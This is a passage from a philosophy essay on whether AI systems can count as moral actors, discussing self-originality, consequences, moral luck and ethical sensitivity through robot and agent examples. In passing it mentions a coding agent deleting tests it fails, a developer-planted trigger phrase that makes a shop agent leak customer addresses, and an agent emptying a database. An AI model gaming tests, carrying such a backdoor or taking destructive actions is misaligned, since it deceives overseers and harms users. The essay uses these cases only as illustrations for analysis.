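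If Diana's plan does make a difference, the makers of AlphaGo Zero are in a different position from hers. They wanted it to win at Go, but they did not and could not select its moves. Unpredictability matters here because people who cannot foresee a particular act cannot have planned it, although their ignorance does not make the system the source of the act. They may still have planned acts of that kind, as when a developer trains an agent to sell insurance without knowing whom it will approach.

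### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody could be the ultimate source of their actions, whether or not determinism is true. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on their character, preferences and ways of thinking. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would therefore have to be responsible for those traits, which would require having chosen them. But they would need some standard to guide that choice, and they would have to be responsible for that standard too. They could only have chosen it by an earlier standard, and so on without end.

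Suppose an AI system rewrites its own code until none of the original remains. Each revision follows standards the system already had, and the earliest of those standards came from its makers. The woman who started eating breakfast for her colleagues' sake is in the same position, because she did not choose everything that made her care about them.

If self-originality meant being an ultimate source, no person or machine would pass the combined test for being a moral actor. Courts and ordinary people use a less demanding standard. List points out that a judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the criminal controlled the whole process that formed their character. Strawson could reply that a useful practice may still rest on an illusion. But his target is a kind of responsibility strong enough to make eternal punishment in hell just, and a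 system can be the source of an act in a weaker sense without having that responsibility.

### Endorsement, ownership and the hard line

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offers one weaker sense of being the origin of an action. People have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict takes a drug while wishing that the craving did not move him, while a willing addict wants it to move him. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own. On this view, it does not matter how he came to endorse the desire, even if a designer helped produce that endorsement.

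Suppose a coding agent tends to delete tests that its program fails, then writes in its notes that it should stop doing this, and stops. That looks like at least a functional counterpart of a desire about a desire. On Frankfurt's view, it would not count against the agent that its developer had trained it to make such corrections. Many philosophers find this too generous. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) describes the standard worry that people raised under oppression may sincerely endorse the values their oppressors taught them.

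John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore add a condition about history. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they require that the process behind an action respond to reasons and be the agent's own. An agent makes a process its own by coming to see itself as the source of what it does and as a fair target of praise and blame. This view of itself must rest on evidence in the right way, so an implanted belief would not count.

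This condition is hard for a language model to meet. A developer can train one to produce the sentence "I am responsible for what I do", but the sentence would then show only what the training rewarded. An agent that found in its records that its own commands had emptied a database would have some evidence about its effects in the world. We could still doubt whether the agent regarded itself as open to blame or had merely learned how people talk. But being built by someone would not disqualify it.

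Mele also considers how people acquired their values. In one example, Ann has become a hard-working philosopher through years of choices. Her colleague Beth has different values until brainwashers, acting for their dean, give her Ann's values overnight. The two now think alike, but Mele considers only Ann autonomous. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) gives a version of the underlying condition, on which a person is autonomous only if the values that determine her behaviour include none that she cannot shed and that came from processes bypassing her control over her own mind.

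In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) use this account to argue that even a robot with all the capacities usually required for moral agency would lack autonomy, because of its history as a product of engineering. The argument fits some kinds of engineering better than others. If a developer retrains an agent that can already weigh its aims, and gives it new ones that it cannot shed, the agent is in much the same position as Beth. But a network at the start of training, like a newborn baby, has no control over itself that anyone could bypass. If shaping a mind at that stage is enough to remove autonomy, the argument would count against human autonomy too.

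The American philosopher Michael McKenna accepts that the manipulated Plum is like an ordinary person. In 2008 he called this a "hard-line" reply to Pereboom, as opposed to "soft-line" replies, which deny the likeness. He starts from Case 4, in which Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He argues that it is at least an open question whether such a man is responsible for murder, and that if no difference between neighbouring cases matters, the question stays open back to Case 1. He adds that the argument against Plum's responsibility looks weaker once we remember how rich Plum's mental life is.

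On the hard line, being designed does not excuse a system that has everything Plum has. The reply does not make a vacuum robot responsible, because the robot lacks Plum's abilities. But anyone who applies it to Case 1 must take seriously the idea that a man is responsible for a decision that other people produced in him a moment earlier. That goes too far for self-originality, because any account of where the decision came from has to include the neuroscientists who are steering it.

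### Arguments aimed at machines

Patrick Hew's *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014) offers a formal version of the programmer objection. For Hew, a moral agent is one that deserves praise or blame. He begins with a mousetrap, which deserves neither. It follows rules, such as "if the pressure on the trigger is high enough, snap shut", but people supplied all of them. Let *S* be a system, *S*′ whatever supplied its rules, *S*″ whatever supplied the rules of *S*′, and so on. A system can have several suppliers, so there may be many such chains. Hew denies that *S* is a moral agent if every chain reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human being who is outside all the systems earlier in that chain.

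Hew argues that learning does not make a machine the origin of its actions. A learning program changes its rules, but it does so through a fixed program that humans wrote. He also rejects the idea that human responsibility fades when machines build machines over many generations. A mousetrap made by the last machine in the series is the same mousetrap a person might have made by hand. He allows one exception, a loop in which a machine builds a second machine that rewrites the first until its rules no longer resemble the originals. In 2014 he thought this was beyond any foreseeable technology.

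The difficulty is to explain why people can be the origin of their actions if machines built by others can't. Hew answers that an adult in her right mind supplies some of her own rules. But so does an agent that writes notes for its own later use. Hew would separate the agent's changing notes from the fixed program that revises them. The same separation is possible in a human being, whose opinions change while the way her brain cells strengthen their connections stays much the same. She didn't supply that mechanism herself, but she passes Hew's test because it traces back to evolution and not to another human. If a laboratory assembled an exact copy of her from scratch, the copy would fail because her mechanism would trace back to the laboratory, even though the two women would think and choose in the same way.

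Deborah Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer Systems* that artefacts have intentionality, or directedness, because their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A landmine can kill a child years after a war without further human help. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways to break in. Its designer may no longer know how it works, but "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn". On her account, this ignorance makes the designer's conduct risky but does not make the program an independent agent.

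Johnson is persuasive about the landmine, which learns nothing after soldiers bury it. Her analysis of the learning program shows that designer, program and user all contribute, so the program could still be one source among several. Her argument that computers can never be moral agents by themselves also depends on the claim that only a free being can form an intention to act. John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John picks up the gun and fires. Johnson attributes the difference to a freedom that she admits is somewhat mysterious. But if nothing about John explains why he fired and Jack did not, John is no more the origin of the shot than a robot is the origin of a turn it makes at random.

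Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They argue that a bacterium continually adjusts its behaviour to survive, whereas an AI system pursues objectives that its makers fixed. But a bacterium did not choose the goal of survival, so having a goal it did not choose cannot be what disqualifies the AI system. A more important difference is that the bacterium's activity keeps it alive, while a shop's software agent gains nothing from the shop's success. This may show that the agent has no interests of its own, but a person who works only for someone else's benefit is still the one who does the work. Formosa and colleagues also describe language models as unable to learn from experience in real time, which fits a plain chatbot better than an agent with a memory. They allow that future systems may have some form of moral agency.

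### Training and upbringing

Formosa and colleagues also compare AI training to an oppressive upbringing, because developers impose values on a system that cannot critically revise them. The comparison suggests that AI systems and people differ in degree, since people who grow up under oppression can still act, and some later reject what they learned.

Parents and developers both shape behaviour without specifying it in full. A father who praises his daughter for sharing does not set the connections in her brain, just as a developer who rewards helpful answers does not set a model's weights one by one. A language model also learns from text by millions of uncoordinated people, much as a child takes in a culture. But a developer has far more control. Developers can go back to an earlier copy of a model and train it again, while parents cannot return a child to the age of four and try a different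 school. A child also starts with hunger, temperament and a will to resist, whereas a new network starts from mostly random numbers, and what it comes to favour depends on the data and rewards it receives.

White notes in *Autonomous Reboot* that parents expect children to grow into autonomy, whereas people expect tools to be reliable from the start. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Arbib, who holds that the path of a human life grows out of the person's own experience. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that a robot made for human purposes could not be free. Rosas (2012), in *The Holy Will of Ethical Machines*, replies that people, too, choose within a range of possibilities that they did not set. A robot that could choose between several professions according to what society needed would have such a range. Likewise, a daughter whose parents raised her to take over the family farm is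 still the one who decides to sell the cows.

The largest difference between training and upbringing is that parents gradually lose control of their children, while a company can retrain its model whenever it dislikes what the model does. If it retrains the model every week, the model's conduct follows the company's wishes more than the model's own past, and the model becomes more like Plum in Case 1. However, a developer cannot change the copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, although those people can. Humans can also remain under this kind of control, since a cult may go on correcting its members' thoughts for decades. Training and upbringing therefore differ in degree, though the difference is large for many systems in use.

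### Three versions of self-originality

Whether the programmer objection succeeds depends on what the first condition of the combined test requires. The table compares three versions of that requirement.

| Behaviour originates in a system only if | Ordinary adult | Ernie | Agent that revises its own notes | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is the ultimate source of what it is | No | No | No | No |
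| nobody designed it | Yes | No | No | No |
| its own history shapes what it does, it can partly correct that influence, and nobody else is steering it or planned the particular act | Yes | Not for the act Diana planned | To some extent | No |

No one can meet the requirement of being an ultimate source, as Strawson's argument shows. People meet the requirement that nobody designed the system and machines do not, but this requirement would also exclude the laboratory's copy of an ordinary woman, even though the copy makes decisions exactly as she does. The third version avoids both problems. It does not require a choice to be uncaused or unpredictable, and it allows several people or systems to share in the origin of an act.

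Defenders of the hard line would drop the clause about planning, since they think Ernie's act is as much his own as anyone's is. The clause still matters for machines, even though no developer has Diana's foresight. Suppose a developer secretly trains a shop's agent to send out customers' addresses whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The leak originates with the developer, who planned it, even if the agent works out for itself which files to open. But nobody planned the repairs that the agent makes based on its own notes, so the agent can fairly be called their source.

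## Which consequences are morally relevant?

Even if a shop's software agent is the source of the repairs it makes, it is a moral actor only if it also meets the second condition of the combined test, that it "has morally relevant consequences". Repairing a database helps the owner and perhaps a few customers. It is unclear whether that is enough, because the condition doesn't specify whether the effects must actually happen or whom they must affect.

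### Morally qualifiable actions and the threshold

In the best-known version of the condition, Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. The definition identifies only which actions are open to moral judgement, and is meant to be neutral between theories that judge actions by their results and theories that judge them by the agent's intentions.

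Floridi and Sanders give the example of two carers, H and W, whom an observer watches through a security camera as they look after a hospital patient. Both carers record the patient's condition, change their decisions when new information comes in and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer who can't tell which is which should accept both as moral agents. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a camera might also fail to show the difference between a real banknote and a forgery, and it would not follow that both are money.

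To judge whether a moral agent is good or evil, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold. An observer chooses a level of abstraction and combines the values of its observables into a single number by means of a threshold function *T*. People then set a tolerance *τ*, the highest value they will accept. If *x* stands for the observed values at a given moment, the agent is morally good as long as

*T*(*x*) ≤ *τ* at every moment.

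*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* counts an agent as evil if even one of its actions violates the threshold. For the futuristic hospital thermostat, the function *T* is the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the level the staff want for them. *T* can be an exact formula, but the tolerance comes from human ethical judgement.

Calling an agent evil for a single violation is harsh, since a nurse who makes one serious mistake in thirty years would be evil. Floridi and Sanders soften this standard in their example of a program that filters unwanted email. In 2001 they held that the filter acted badly if it misfiled any message, but they later found it more realistic, for a filter that keeps learning, to set a maximum percentage of misfiled messages. Both thresholds apply to agents that already count as moral, so a filter that never makes a mistake is still a moral agent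 in their sense and is morally good.

### Two delivery robots

Two identical delivery robots, A and B, leave the same depot with the same software. A child runs out of a doorway in front of robot A, which hits her and breaks her ankle. Nobody runs in front of robot B. Suppose the parcels are unimportant, so injuries are the only effects that matter. If the combined test requires actual effects, only robot A is a moral actor. If possible effects are enough, both robots are moral actors, because either could have hit the child.

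The words "can cause" and "capable" in Floridi and Sanders's definition suggest that possible effects count. But Floridi and Sanders also write that they cannot say whether H and W are moral agents until the two become involved in some moral action. The charitable reading is that observers don't know what H and W are capable of until they see it. Taken strictly, the remark would make both carers' status as moral agents depend on whether a patient happened to be in the bed.

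Robot A and robot B differ only in luck. Philosophers have argued about this kind of luck since the 1970s, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though a significant aspect of what we judge depends on factors beyond their control. Williams expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction. Moral luck conflicts with what the encyclopedia calls the Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess depends on factors under their control.

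Everyday judgements often ignore that principle. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2014) discusses people who think worse of one driver than another because his driving had worse results, although the results may have depended on the safety features of the car he hit. Nagel calls this resultant luck and distinguishes it from luck in people's circumstances, their character and the causes that determine their actions.

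Accounts differ on whether people blame a careful driver more if he causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two drivers who take every precaution, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road, and says we are reluctant to blame that driver more. *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, a textbook chapter, gives nearly the same example with a pedestrian and reports that we do tend to blame the driver who hit someone. Williams's idea of agent-regret could explain why we react differently to the two drivers without blaming one more than the other. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a kind of regret that a passenger beside him won't, and we would think less of him if he shrugged the death off.

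In all these cases, luck affects how we judge the drivers or how they feel, but not whether they are moral agents. The driver who got home safely is just as open to moral judgement as the one who didn't. Even a philosopher who fully accepts moral luck therefore has reason to reject the requirement of actual effects, because it would make robot B's moral agency depend on luck.

Some invented figures show how odd the result would be. Suppose that each robot makes 6,000 trips a year and injures someone on average once in 100,000 trips. Then:

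- the expected number of injuries per robot per year is 6,000 × 0.00001 = 0.06;
- the chance that a given robot injures at least one person in a year is 1 − 0.99999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 5.8 per cent;
- the chance that exactly one of the two robots does so is 2 × 0.058 × 0.942, or about 11 per cent.

Over ten years, the chance that a given robot injures someone rises to about 45 per cent. If a system had to have actual effects to be a moral actor, robots would tend to become moral actors simply by covering more distance.

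The same figures show a weakness in the threshold. Suppose that the city tolerates two injuries per 100,000 trips. The robots' true rate is half of that, so both should count as good. But a threshold on observable quantities has to use the observed rate. After a year, robot A has caused one injury in 6,000 trips, which is about 17 per 100,000 and more than eight times the tolerance. Robot B has caused none. A fleet of 500 such robots makes three million trips a year and should cause about 30 injuries, give or take five or six. The tolerance for that many trips is 60, so the fleet will almost never exceed it by bad luck. We can therefore use a threshold on rare accidents to judge whether a model of robot is acceptable, but it is little help in judging a single robot.

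### Foreseeable effects and omissions

A reasonable limit is to count only the possible effects that someone who knew the system and its usual surroundings could foresee. Without a limit, every chess program would always be a moral actor, since a hostage's life might come to depend on the game. Such an observer could foresee a child running into a robot's path, but not that a particular pedestrian would wait three seconds for the robot, miss a bus and lose a job. The robot itself need not foresee anything, because the combined test requires no understanding. Blame also requires foreseeability, but in that case it depends on what the person being blamed could have known.

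It is also difficult to decide which omissions count. Suppose a delivery robot rolls past a man who has collapsed on the pavement, and he dies because nobody calls an ambulance. Among people, failing to act can matter as much as acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of a woman who may deserve blame for refusing to help someone she sees drowning. But if every failure to help counted, a nearby lamp post would also count as having let the man die.

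One way to exclude the lamp post is to count an omission only if the system could have detected the problem and done something about it. Another is to count it only if someone was relying on the system to act. A care system that doesn't alert the family when an elderly woman stops moving meets both requirements. A delivery robot with a camera, a phone link and software that recognises people lying on the ground meets only the first. Ability seems the better criterion because the combined test is supposed to classify systems by what they are, and a rule based on reliance would change the robot's status whenever the neighbours changed their expectations.

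### Is the condition trivial?

Even with these limits, almost every machine will foreseeably help or annoy somebody. Floridi and Sanders weaken their own case by giving MENACE, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, a moral role "with a little contrivance". They imagine a similar machine as the opponent in a commercial computer game. If it keeps losing after a reasonable learning period, customers win too easily and the game may fail in the market, so they count its losing as unethical. If such an effect is morally relevant, the consequence condition excludes very little, and the combined test amounts to self-originality alone.

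Setting a minimum size for the effects doesn't solve the problem, because small effects add up. If a robot makes one pedestrian wait four seconds on each trip, no one has much to complain about, but over a year the fleet of 500 takes up more than 3,300 hours of other people's time.

A better test is whether a system's options differ in how good or bad they are for those affected. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the delivery robot can go past a school, where it injures someone in 3 of every 100,000 trips, or down a back lane, where the rate is 0.5. At 6,000 trips a year, the expected number of injuries is 0.18 a year if it always goes past the school and 0.03 if it always takes the lane. Its choice of route therefore has morally relevant consequences, unlike its choice between two equally safe charging bays.

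On this version, a system meets the condition if, in its normal working circumstances, some of its options are foreseeably better or worse than others for those who count morally. An ordinary chess program doesn't meet it, because in normal play all its moves are equally harmless. Neither does Huber's speedometer, which has no options. The repair also connects the two halves of the combined test, since the effects that count are those of behaviour the system might have varied. The revised condition still admits many simple systems, such as an email filter that can hold back a message from a hospital. Anyone who finds that absurd probably objects to the test as a whole.

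### Wrongs that harm nobody

Kantians, followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, object by contrast that the condition is too narrow. They hold that an act is wrong because of the principle behind it, whether or not it has bad results. On this view, a man who tells a lie that hurts nobody has still done wrong, and so has an assassin whose gun jams. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein describes a stranger who enters your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, naps in your bed on sheets he brought, and leaves no trace. You lose nothing and never find out, but it is natural to think that he has wronged you.

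The combined test can accommodate the assassin if possible effects count, because firing a gun at someone is the kind of act that kills. The lie and the nap are harder to accommodate, since both may have been certain to do no harm. A defender of the test can reply that these are examples of wrong acts, whereas the test classifies actors. The stranger who takes the nap meets the condition because he could also have set fire to the house. To refute the test, Kantians need an agent that can do wrong but can't affect anyone for better or worse, and few human beings are like that.

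The same reply applies to Kant's example of a merchant who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business. Misselhorn places her functional moral agents between this merchant and someone who acts out of duty. The consequence condition can't distinguish the merchant from a rival who is honest on principle, because their customers pay the same prices, but it doesn't have to, since both are moral actors.

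Machines can do far fewer things than people, so a machine could be the counterexample that Kantians need. For example, a small survey robot might cross private gardens at night. It is too light to mark the grass, and it records only soil temperatures that nobody will ever use. It can't help or harm anyone, but the owners are entitled to keep it out. The best repair is to count violating people's entitlements as a morally relevant consequence, whether or not it leaves them worse off. A threshold can still work, because we can observe how often the robot enters without permission and set the tolerance at zero.

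The drawback is that the test now depends on a theory of rights, and people disagree more about rights than about injuries such as broken ankles. A strict Kantian will still be dissatisfied and will ask whether the robot can act on principles. A fox that crosses the same lawn can't, so it violates nobody's rights.

### Who counts?

Every version of the condition refers to beings or things that count morally. Insects are a good test because people disagree about them so widely. For a vacuum robot in an empty flat, the ladybird may be the only being whose fate is at stake. For the delivery robot, insects could change the whole calculation. Suppose it crushes two ants on each trip. That makes 12,000 dead ants a year, against 0.06 injured people. If one ant's death is *w* times as bad as one injury to a person, the ants account for most of the expected harm whenever

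2*w* > 0.00001, that is, whenever *w* is greater than 1/200,000.

Someone who gives ants even a very small weight may therefore have to conclude that the robot's main moral effect is on ants.

Kant thought that we have duties only to rational beings, which leaves ants out. Many later philosophers hold that any creature that can feel counts. In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which states that there is at least a realistic possibility that insects are conscious. Others extend moral concern to all living things. Floridi and Sanders argue in *Artificial Evil* that actions can be good or evil even when no biologically sentient being takes part, and that artificial agents can suffer evil as well as commit it. On this view, one program could wrong another by corrupting it. But as more things count, fewer systems have no morally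 relevant consequences, and the triviality objection applies again.

Floridi and Sanders observe that philosophers have steadily enlarged the class of moral patients, to include animals and the environment, while leaving the class of moral agents much as it was. Under the combined test, counting more things as moral patients can make more systems moral agents. Suppose a greenhouse robot learns where to spray and never meets a person. It may fail the test if insects don't count morally, but it passes if they do, although the robot itself is the same in both cases. This makes sense because if scientists discovered that aphids feel pain, they would also learn that the robot had been hurting them all along.

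However, many disputes about insects concern values, and no discovery will settle them. Two people can agree about everything the robot does and still disagree about whether it is a moral actor. Anyone applying the combined test should therefore state which beings they count as morally relevant, as well as the level of abstraction they are using.

### Moral factors without moral agency

Some philosophers deny that having moral effects is a reason to call anything an agent. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, responds to writers who extend moral agency even to simple artefacts. The sociologist Bruno Latour pointed out that a speed bump enforces the same rule as a police officer who waves cars down. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson counted a speed bump, but not a pothole, as an agent, because the speed bump is directed at cars while the pothole only happens to slow them.

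Brey replies that any intention to slow the cars belongs to the designers and traffic controllers. He adds that calling both the officer and the speed bump agents hides a practical difference, since drivers can argue with the officer, but the only way to influence a speed bump is to move, rebuild or remove it.

Brey proposes "structural ethics", the study of arrangements of people and things and the outcomes they produce. Anything in the arrangement that helps to determine a moral outcome, or that influences someone's moral behaviour, is a "moral factor". A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a given moral principle and negative if it works against it. It is intentional if someone meant it to contribute in that way and accidental otherwise. The table shows his examples for the principle of safe driving.

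| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Speed bump, traffic controller | Oil that someone pours on the road on purpose |
| Accidental | Pothole that makes drivers slow down | Oil that someone spills by mistake |

An investigator who took this approach to the child's broken ankle would look at the robot's speed, the doorway that opens straight onto the pavement, and the delivery schedule that rewards fast trips. Each is a negative factor that someone could change, and the investigator would not have to decide whether the robot acted.

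In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues also want to keep the term "moral agent" for humans. One of their examples is a system Amazon developed to rate job applicants, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". They have no doubt that such systems have a moral impact, but they think separate terms for people and machines better reflect both human responsibility and the machine's contribution.

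Brey's concept of a moral factor also works well in cases involving luck. Something is a moral factor in an injury just by contributing to it, so robot A is a factor in the child's injury and robot B is not. This implies nothing about what kind of thing either robot is. Actual effects are therefore a sensible criterion for moral factors, though a poor one for moral actors.

The concept's weakness is its breadth. Suppose a delivery robot has learned from its own trips to prefer the route past the school because it is faster. Brey's scheme classes both this robot and the accidental oil spill as accidental negative factors. Yet the robot's preference came from its own history and could change with further experience, which matters to anyone trying to prevent the next injury. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for machines that can deliberate about right and wrong but can't bear responsibility.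 The delivery robot doesn't deliberate in this way, so the term doesn't fit it. The combined test does distinguish the robot from the oil, because it is based partly on where a system's behaviour comes from.

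## Are the two conditions enough?

A delivery robot that learns its own routes passes the combined test, and spilled oil fails it, which seems right. It is less clear that everything that passes belongs in the same class as an adult human. If "moral actor" is only a label for whatever meets the two conditions, the conditions are enough by definition. The claim that they are enough is worth disputing only if a moral actor is also something that can act rightly or wrongly, as moral agents in the usual sense can. To refute that claim, a critic needs an example of a system that meets both conditions but that nobody could sensibly accuse of doing wrong.

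### Nine cases

The table uses the repaired versions of both conditions. The first is that a system's own history shapes what it does, without anyone else steering it or planning the particular act. The second is that its normal options differ in how good or bad they are for those who count morally.

Several authors would dispute the results. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) holds that dogs are not moral agents because they act but cannot deliberate on reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, excludes toddlers, who can act but lack moral concepts. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models do not make choices at all.

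| Case | Source of its behaviour? | Options that matter morally? | Combined test | Do leading authors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | Fails | Yes |
| Digital watch with a pill alarm | No | No | Fails | Yes |
| Chess program that learns | To some extent | No | Fails | Yes, including Misselhorn |
| Ordinary robot vacuum | Barely, unless it learns | Yes, if insects count | Usually fails | Yes |
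| Aircraft autopilot | Only if it learns | Yes | Passes if it learns | Mostly not |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Passes | Floridi and Sanders do; Himma and Semler do not |
| Toddler | Yes | Yes | Passes | Semler does not |
| Language-model agent with its own notes | To some extent | Yes | Passes to that extent | Keshet does not |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Passes | Yes |

A conventional autopilot holds the height and heading that the crew have set, correcting its own output much as a thermostat does. It meets both conditions only if operating with nobody at the controls is enough for self-originality. But suppose an autopilot learns from its own flights which corrections keep the plane steady in turbulence and which throw passengers against the ceiling. Its history now shapes what it does, and its choice of correction can help or harm hundreds of people. It therefore meets both conditions, even though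 its only information about the passengers may be a limit on acceleration.

A dog meets both conditions more easily. A terrier that bites the postman could have stayed on its mat, nobody told it to bite, and the bite hurts. A two-year-old who throws a stone at another child also meets them. The two-year-old's parents will say that throwing stones is wrong, but largely so that their child will one day understand it.

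A defender of the test can accept these results. Floridi and Sanders count search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents, though not as responsible ones. This position is consistent, but calling the terrier a moral actor then means only that the bite came from the terrier and was bad for the postman. If a moral actor has to be able to do wrong, the two conditions are not enough.

### Noticing what matters morally

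An obvious third condition is ethical sensitivity, the capacity to detect and respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. James Moor's scale of ethical agents turns largely on this capacity. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example for each step:

- Ethical impact agents have moral effects. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in camel races in Qatar.
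- Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, as a safe autopilot does.
- Explicit ethical agents work with moral information, for example by using formal methods to estimate the utility, or overall benefit, of each option.
- Full ethical agents make explicit moral judgements and can generally justify them. An average adult is one.

On this scale, designers get the credit for an ordinary autopilot's safe conduct and for a cash machine's honesty in paying out the right amount. A slot machine that keeps people playing has a vice that its designers built in. The learning autopilot is harder to place, because its designers chose the limit on acceleration but not the corrections it makes to stay within that limit.

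Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote an early book on machine morality, rate systems separately for autonomy and for ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy and a little sensitivity, which comes entirely from its designer. MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, has much more sensitivity but hardly any autonomy, while an autopilot has a lot of autonomy but hardly any sensitivity. The combined test covers only autonomy. Its consequence condition can't replace sensitivity, because the amount of harm a system can do is a poor guide to how well it detects morally relevant facts. An autopilot can kill three hundred people without detecting that anyone is on board, and MedEthEx can hurt hardly anyone even though it deals only with moral problems.

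It is harder to decide how much sensitivity is enough. Consider again the delivery robot, whose chance of injuring someone is 0.000025 higher on a trip past the school than on one down the back lane. Suppose the school route takes 20 minutes and the lane 23, and an engineer makes the robot minimise the length of the trip in minutes plus *c* times the chance of an injury. It will take the lane whenever

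0.000025*c* > 3, that is, whenever *c* is greater than 120,000 minutes, or about twelve weeks per injury.

This robot estimates the good and bad effects of its options, much as Moor's explicit ethical agents do. But it responds to a number that happens to stand for injuries. If the engineer relabelled the injuries as scratches on the paintwork and kept the numbers the same, the robot would choose the same route by the same calculation.

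Semler sets a higher standard by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: identifying morally relevant features as morally relevant, treating them as reasons for or against an action, and controlling one's decisions so that they would change if the reasons were different. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick path home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He might notice that the injury matters morally and still not count it against the quick path. The delivery robot, by contrast, counts injuries against a route without identifying them as morally relevant.

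Identifying something as a moral matter requires moral concepts. Semler suggests that this involves at least telling moral norms, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventional ones, such as the rule about which side the fork goes on. Children begin to draw this distinction at about three, so the toddler with the stone may be only months away from it. Semler also requires moral understanding, as described by the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, someone who understands why a joke was cruel can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work from the reason to the verdict or from the verdict to the reason. She can also do this for a similar joke.

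These abilities come in degrees. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks that even bees respond to some moral reasons, and so requires moral agents to respond to them *adequately*, with the average human as the standard. A dog that comes over when its owner cries falls well short of that. Adding the condition therefore excludes the autopilot, the dog and, for now, the toddler.

The language-model agent does better than any of them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) reports that in some studies people rated language models' moral answers as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that such ratings show what people think of the output, not that the model understands anything. It adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. Suppose a shop has misled a customer. On Monday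 the shop's agent argues for a refund, and on Tuesday, after a differently worded request, it argues against one. The agent detected the deception both times, which the autopilot could not do, but its response depended on who asked and how.

### Belief-like and desire-like states

Misselhorn suggests what it could mean for a machine to respond to a moral reason. She adopts an account of reasons that goes back to David Hume. On this account, for example, a woman gives to a charity because she wants to reduce suffering and believes that her donation will do so.

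A care system can have counterparts of both the belief and the desire. One internal state tracks whether an elderly woman has moved since breakfast, and another makes the system favour outcomes in which she is safe. Together they cause it to ring her daughter. Misselhorn calls such states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires because they function like beliefs and desires but involve no conscious experience. She calls a system a functional moral agent if it uses such states to process moral information and acts on the result.

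This position lies between two others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we can attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we predict best by doing so, such as a chess computer. Misselhorn considers this standard too weak because it ignores the system's internal workings. At the other extreme, John Searle imagines a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. The man gives good answers but understands none of them. Searle concludes that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Misselhorn replies that functional moral agency does not require real understanding, so Searle's argument does not rule it out.

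A functional moral agent's status therefore depends on people. The same machinery can be described in terms of meanings, connections or mere transitions between states, and human purposes determine which description to use. Misselhorn's example is a chatbot that detects when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out and the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen. The last surviving human, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent.

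However, if humanity went extinct, the chatbot would have nobody to help as well as nobody to interpret it. Suppose instead that a robot is still running in an abandoned animal shelter, finds a dog with a broken leg and splints the leg. Nobody is there to interpret the robot's states, but they still track the injury and cause the robot to act. The combined test counts this robot as a moral actor if it learns and dogs count morally. Misselhorn's own account of quasi-beliefs seems to support the same verdict, because what a state causes does not depend on whether anyone is watching. If she rejects that verdict, she has to explain why the last human's thoughts are about the dog in a way that the robot's states are not. She answers that full moral agents have consciousness and genuine intentionality, meaning that their states are about things in their own right.

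### The standard view

Many philosophers make these further capacities a requirement for moral agency of any kind. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, call this the standard view and quote Himma's definition of it. Something is a moral agent if and only if it is an agent with the capacities for

1. making free choices;
2. deliberating about what one ought to do; and
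3. understanding and applying moral rules correctly in paradigm cases.

Himma explains free choice with an example of its absence. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry does not freely choose what he does next. A free agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour, which is close to self-originality. Himma's definition differs from the combined test mainly in the other two capacities it requires. To know right from wrong, Himma says, one needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and a grasp of basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it. One must also recognise which facts make a principle apply, such as a loaded gun pointing at someone's head, and apply the principles correctly in clear cases.

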